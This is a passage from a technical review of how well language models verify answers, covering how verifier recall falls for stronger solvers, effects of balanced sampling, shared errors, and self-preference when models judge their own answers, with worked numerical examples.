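These calculations for new solvers assume that the verifier's recalls stay the same, but Zhou and colleagues found in *Variation in Verification* (September 2025) that they change. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each as both solver and verifier. Each model gave 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of all answers to it that were wrong.

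Correct-answer recall fell steadily as problems became harder, partly because verifiers that solved the problems again made more mistakes. Error recall had no clear relationship with difficulty for ordinary models, but it fell on harder problems for two models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

Error recall depended more on the solver. When verifying mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Correct-answer recall was high for nearly all pairs and rose slightly with stronger solvers, but error recall fell much more, so J fell.

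A precision prediction can be far off if error recall differs between solvers. Suppose a researcher measures an error recall of 68% and a correct-answer recall of 95% on the weaker solver's answers, then applies both rates to a solver that is right 80% of the time. The predicted precision is 92.2%, a gain of 12.2 points over the solver's accuracy. If error recall on the stronger solver's answers is 17%, precision is 82.1% and the gain is only 2.1 points.

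Zhou and colleagues argue that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch because the errors themselves differ. Weak solvers more often contradict themselves, make arithmetic slips or never state a final answer, while strong solvers tend to follow a mistaken assumption through consistently. A language model that examined the wrong answers found fewer surface errors in those from stronger solvers. Zhou and colleagues also largely ruled out another explanation, that strong solvers fail only on hard problems, where checking is harder too. They measured error recall only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, and used one wrong answer per solver for each problem.

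Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the decline. Suppose a verifier rejects 90% of truly wrong answers and accepts 95% of truly correct ones, whichever solver wrote them, and the key is wrong for 2% of questions. If the solver is right 60% of the time, the verifier's measured error recall is about 88%. If the solver is right 97% of the time, it is about 57%, because nearly 40% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. The filter that Zhou and colleagues used does not remove such questions, because every solver will give at least one answer that disagrees with a faulty key. The evidence on surface errors suggests that strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch, but the true decline may be smaller than the measured one.

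Filtering answers with a verifier can make a weaker solver nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B, but the difference fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. With the strongest solvers, GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither could catch many of those solvers' errors.

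Zhou and colleagues also found cases where J was negative. Suppose a hard question has three options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It then rejects every correct answer. When the solver is also wrong, the two pick the same option half the time, so the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers. Balanced accuracy is 25%, J is −0.5, and every accepted answer is wrong. On problems with many possible answers, two wrong answers seldom match, so the same verifier would reject nearly everything and have a J close to zero.

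Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but checking a fact requires the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Evidence from newer models

Both studies used models that are old by current standards. Zhou and colleagues used models released between 2024 and spring 2025. The 37 models that Lu and colleagues tested in November 2025 date from the same period and have at most 72 billion parameters. Results from 2026 support the main conclusion, though none comes from repeating the original experiment with a full range of current solvers and verifiers.

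*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well solvers' explanations help a rater judge whether their answers are correct. The seven solvers ranged from 7-billion-parameter models to Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and three language models served as raters. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate solvers tended to score among the lowest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark, scores for correctly accepted answers were similar for all solvers. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found.

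In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, results also depended on the test set. On questions that combine text and images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of other models' correct answers and 40.2% of their wrong ones, giving a J of 0.44. None of the 56 pairs reduced the number of human labels needed on these questions, while six did on the text questions.

The ranking of verifiers can change with the kind of error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted flaw. Models that were better at spotting invented facts tended to be worse at spotting omitted qualifications, with a rank correlation of −0.86. On a set of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall but caught only 59.2% of the omissions, 11.3 percentage points less than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A verifier's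 error recall is an average over the errors in the test, so it will change if the solver makes different errors.

### What balancing the sample repairs and hides

Many researchers avoid the base-rate problem by testing verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues selected eight answers per solver for each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. In a balanced sample, a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, and ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Balancing also provides enough wrong answers to measure error recall for a strong solver. In a random sample of 200 answers from a solver that is right 95% of the time, only about ten would be wrong.

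However, precision in a balanced sample applies only to a solver that is right half the time. The example verifier's precision would be 90.5% in such a sample, compared with 51.4% for the weakest solver in the first table and 99.4% for the strongest.

Balancing each problem separately can also change the recalls, because it changes which problems the answers come from. A solver's correct answers come mostly from easy problems and its wrong answers mostly from hard ones, but a sample with four correct and four wrong answers per problem gives all problems equal weight. Suppose again that the solver is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 10% on the hard half. The verifier accepts 98% of correct answers to easy problems and 70% to hard ones. It rejects 95% of wrong answers to easy problems and 60% to hard ones.

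| Sample | Correct-answer recall | Error recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as the solver produces them | 95.2% | 63.5% | 0.59 |
| Equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each problem | 84.0% | 77.5% | 0.62 |

The balanced sample understates correct-answer recall by 11 points and overstates error recall by 14. J barely changes because the two differences nearly cancel. An operator who relied on the balanced figures would expect the verifier to miss 22.5% of the solver's errors, but it would miss 36.5%.

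Researchers who balance their samples can report solver accuracy before balancing, along with both recalls for each solver and difficulty level, so that readers can weight the recalls to match the answers they expect. If the solver is new, readers still need to check a sample of its wrong answers, because its errors may be harder to catch than those in the test.

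## Whether models judge their own answers differently

Many published recall figures, including most from VAIR and the physics study, come from verifiers judging work they did not produce. In self-verification, the model that made a mistake also has to find it. Rates measured on other models' answers apply to self-verification only if a model judges its own answers the same way.

### When solver and verifier make the same mistake

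A model that misreads a question may well misread it again. If it checks its answer by solving the problem a second time, the same misreading produces the same wrong answer and the model accepts it, so a match between the two answers shows only that the model is consistent.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. When it solves them again, it reproduces 570 of the correct answers and 320 of the 400 wrong ones, and it accepts the answers it reproduces. Its false acceptance rate is 80%, and 64.0% of the accepted answers are correct, only four points more than the 60% without the check. If a different model checked the answers and reproduced the same 570 correct ones but only 80 of the wrong ones, 87.7% of the accepted answers would be correct.

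In studies of whether a model agrees with itself, a model can achieve perfect agreement by calling every answer correct, as Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In some of their tasks, they therefore ask the model for a deliberately wrong answer half the time and test whether its verdict matches the request. But a model that gives a wrong answer when asked for a correct one, and then calls that answer correct, still counts as consistent.

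Using a different model as the verifier helps less if the two models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had the same developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate.

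If a verifier solves the problem again, its false acceptance rate is the chance that it is also wrong multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same wrong answer. If another model fails half of the questions that the solver fails and picks the same wrong option 87% of the time, it accepts 43.5% of the solver's errors. A published measure of shared errors can't always replace this rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. If two models each fail 20 questions, both fail 10 of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10, that measure is 8 out of 30, or 27%, while the false acceptance rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

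### False acceptance in medical image questions

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026, later revised) provides the most detailed evidence on self-verification. It tested six small vision-language models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged its answer in a new conversation that contained only the image, the question and the answer. Another language model graded the answers against reference answers, and an expert agreed with its grades in 98 of 100 cases.

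On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy of about 55% implies that they accepted about 81% of their correct ones, so Youden's J was only about 0.10. The 71.0% matches the average of the paper's results by model, but the results by dataset average 72.9%, even though both tables cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset.

Jin and colleagues use two measures to describe the direction of the errors:

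Bias = (FP − FN) / N

D-Skew = (FP − FN)² / [FP² + FN² + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)]

N is the number of verdicts. Bias is positive when false acceptances outnumber false rejections. D-Skew measures how unequal the two error counts are but doesn't show which is larger. In the original worked table, which has 40 false acceptances and 30 false rejections, Bias is 1.0% and D-Skew is about 0.15%. If the verifier accepted all 1,000 answers, both would be 40%.

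Bias simplifies to the acceptance rate minus solver accuracy, because false acceptances minus false rejections equals accepted answers minus correct answers. A verifier that accepted a random 60% of the answers in the worked table would have a Bias of about zero without being able to tell right from wrong.

Both measures also depend on solver accuracy, which weakens one of the paper's findings. Across the 30 combinations, each 10-point rise in the verifier's error rate went with a rise of 12.3 points in Bias and 12.9 points in D-Skew. Much of this follows from how the measures are calculated, because each extra false acceptance raises the error rate and Bias by the same amount. The false acceptance rate, which does not depend on solver accuracy in this way, rose by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

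When Phi-4-Multimodal judged 68 pairs of opposite answers, yes and no, to the same question about the same image, it accepted both answers in 63 pairs, so its acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. The 71.0% false acceptance rate is not typical of every subject. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images than on medical ones.

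### Separating leniency from acceptance of one's own errors

A model may have a high false acceptance rate on its own answers because it favours its own errors, because it accepts nearly everything, or because its errors look plausible to any verifier. To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six. The verifiers did not know which model had written each answer. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers.

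They then fitted a statistical model with terms for each verifier's general leniency, how readily verifiers accept each solver's errors, and whether the solver and verifier are the same model. The last term gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the error is the verifier's own. It ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, and was statistically significant for all six models. If a verifier would accept another model's error 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises that to 78%, and 8.53 raises it to 93%.

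This is strong evidence that tests on other models' answers understate how often a model accepts its own wrong answers, at least for these models. It doesn't show why, but the models could recognise and favour their own style, or they could miss the same detail in the image both when answering and when checking.

A further experiment used 600 correct and 600 wrong answers. After adjustment for differences between solvers and verifiers, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points. The difference was therefore 7.1 points larger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but this figure varied widely between models, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

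Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for their own answers can't fully explain why models accept more of their own errors. Their greater acceptance of their own correct answers may not be favouritism either. A model that answered a question correctly can probably answer it reliably and so will confirm its answer, but it may be unable to answer a question that another model got right. Models accept more of both their own correct answers and their own wrong ones, so J is only about 0.07 lower for their own answers than for others', a much smaller difference than the odds ratios might suggest.

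### Solving again and feeding verdicts back

The verifier might accept wrong answers because seeing them biases it toward agreement. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the first answer and had the model solve the problem again. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new attempts repeated the error and only 8.3% were correct.

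Hiding the answer therefore did little to correct the errors. When the researchers used this method to verify answers, accepting those that matched the new attempt, false acceptance rose to about 90% and balanced accuracy fell to about 52%. In S²R, too, solving the problem again missed more wrong first answers than checking them another way. Some repetition may come from the procedure, since a model given the same prompt with little randomness tends to give the same answer. Rewording the question might reduce this repetition.

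The verdicts also depended only weakly on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced it with the most similar other image in the dataset, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones, so the swap did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models were not necessarily ignoring the image, because some replacements may have shown the same medical finding.

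The researchers then used the verdicts as feedback. In each of five rounds, the model received its previous answer with the verifier's verdict and explanation, and answered again. Accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 66.9–96.0% ended up wrong but accepted by the verifier, depending on the dataset, and only 1.5–5.9% ended up correct.

False acceptance explains why so few errors were corrected, but not why accuracy fell. The feedback prompt may have contributed, because its template includes a request for "a corrected answer" even after a verdict of "correct". The experiment also didn't test a different model as verifier, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy was specific to self-verification.

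A method that forced the model to look for new evidence did better. If the model accepts an answer, it solves the problem again without seeing that answer, then writes a question about the visual detail that separates the two answers. It then examines the image with both answers hidden, and keeps the first answer only if the observation supports it. False acceptance fell to 39.5%, and balanced accuracy rose to 61.2%. With this check in the feedback loop, final accuracy was 41.27%, so the method prevented the decline without producing a real improvement.

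### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with verification by other models on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They grouped models into families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3. For each of 21 models trained to follow instructions or reason, they averaged the results separately for the model's own answers, answers from others in its family and answers from other families.

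Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only the answers a verifier accepts, was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

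The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-verification as well as the medical study does. When a strong model verifies itself, all the errors come from a strong solver, but its cross-family average includes errors from weak solvers. Zhou and colleagues found that strong solvers' errors are harder for verifiers to catch. More accurate models would therefore accept a larger share of their own errors even if they judged them the same way as other models' equally difficult errors. Weak solvers also leave more room for improvement, which can raise the cross-family gain.

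Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning the texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families. This is consistent with models sharing errors, but similar models may also have similar ability, so similarity may not be the whole cause.

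The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their answers afterwards because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also had the smallest gains from self-verification.

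This explanation makes sense if the later check resembles the earlier one. Suppose a model makes 400 errors in 1,000 answers, then checks its work and corrects 240 of the errors. Repeating the same check would find none of the remaining 160, because the first check missed them. A verifier that looks for different problems could still catch some. The evidence is indirect, however, since phrases don't show that a model has corrected anything, and the four families differ in many other ways.

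The versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 trained for reasoning solved more problems than the base versions but accepted more of their own wrong answers. They gained less from verifying their own answers and more from verifying those of other model families.

### The effect of seeing the reasoning

In apparent contrast, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that models judging their own answers behave much like outside judges who see both the answer and its reasoning. Three Qwen3 models answered factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and judged their answers immediately afterwards. In other tests, they judged the answers as outside judges, with or without the reasoning.

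The table gives recalculated false acceptance rates because the published "overconfidence" figures are defined as shares of wrong answers but add up only if they are treated as shares of all answers.

| Solver and verifier | Judged right after answering | Judged from outside, with reasoning | Judged from outside, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 48.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.9% | 58.2% | 46.2% |
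| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% | 74.1% | 77.4% |

The two smaller models gave almost the same results whether they judged an answer immediately after giving it or from outside with the reasoning shown. In both cases, they accepted more wrong answers than when they saw only the answer. The largest model, by contrast, accepted the fewest wrong answers when it judged them immediately after giving them.

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads the judge whether or not the judge wrote it. This is compatible with the medical results, because the outside judge in the table is the same model as the solver, so if it lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it does so in all three columns. The comparison tests whether a model becomes more lenient when it knows an answer is its own. Jin and colleagues instead tested whether a model accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors without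 being told who made them.

Tu and colleagues also had other models judge Qwen3-8B's answers. On Natural Questions, seeing the reasoning behind the answers raised the false acceptance rate from 50% to 86% for Qwen3-8B and from 77% to 92% for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 29% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge's ability therefore mattered more here than whether it had written the answer. But even the strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose mistakes may be harder to see.

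The smoothness of the reasoning also affected the verdicts. Inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's overall acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. A judge affected by such interruptions may also accept reasoning that flows well too readily, including its own.

The self-judging result comes from one dataset and one model family, and the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Other tasks have produced a different result. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rating their own code patches told correct patches from incorrect ones almost perfectly in a new conversation (area under the ROC curve 0.99), but less well in the conversation where they had just written them (0.89–0.92).

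*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without special reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own reply. They evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it. For errors that models had made on their own, though, presenting the error as the user's led to a correction in only 4.3–10.8% of cases.

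### Separating preference from shared ignorance

Researchers who want to measure a model's preference for its own work need to compare answers that are equally hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* for judges that choose the better of two answers. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and measured how often it preferred its answer to a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's own.

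On a set of general knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65.4% of the vote. It gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions about 42%, so only 23 points were specific to its own answers. Across all the experiments, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The results were similar, but less precise, when Roytburg and colleagues used only responses from other models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Part of the remaining preference may therefore come from the judge's own wording or reasoning.

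The result also depends on whether a study compares scores or rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judging medical answers ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the rest of the panel did. One of them scored its own answers lower than the other judges did because it was a strict judge, but it still placed them above 93.7% of competing answers.

Telling a model who wrote something can itself change the model's rating. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate selections of story elements, a task with no right answer. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for quality and strictness and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With labels, selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4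 points higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

A similar design for verdicts would compare a model M's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on other models' answers to the same questions. A second verifier that doesn't tend to make M's mistakes would judge the same answers. The percentages here are invented.

| Wrong answer under review | M accepts | Second verifier accepts |
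|---|---|---|
| M's own | 85% | 60% |
| Another model's, with the same wrong result | 80% | 60% |
| Another model's, with a different wrong result | 50% | 50% |

M accepts its own version of the wrong result 5 points more often than another model's version. The second verifier accepts both versions equally often, so the 5 points reflect M's preference for its own work rather than more persuasive text. M accepts the shared wrong result 30 points more often than a different wrong result. The second verifier also accepts the shared result more often, by 10 points, so the other 20 points are due to M repeating its mistake.

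The researchers would hide who wrote each answer and present it in a new conversation, then vary the authorship label and the answer's place in the conversation separately. They would also repeat the comparison with correct answers, to see whether M's ability to tell right from wrong changes or only its leniency. If the answer is a single word such as "yes" and the verifier sees no reasoning, M's version and the other model's are identical. If the verifier still accepts M's errors more often, the difference must come from which questions M gets wrong and how, so hiding the author or rewording the answer wouldn't remove it.
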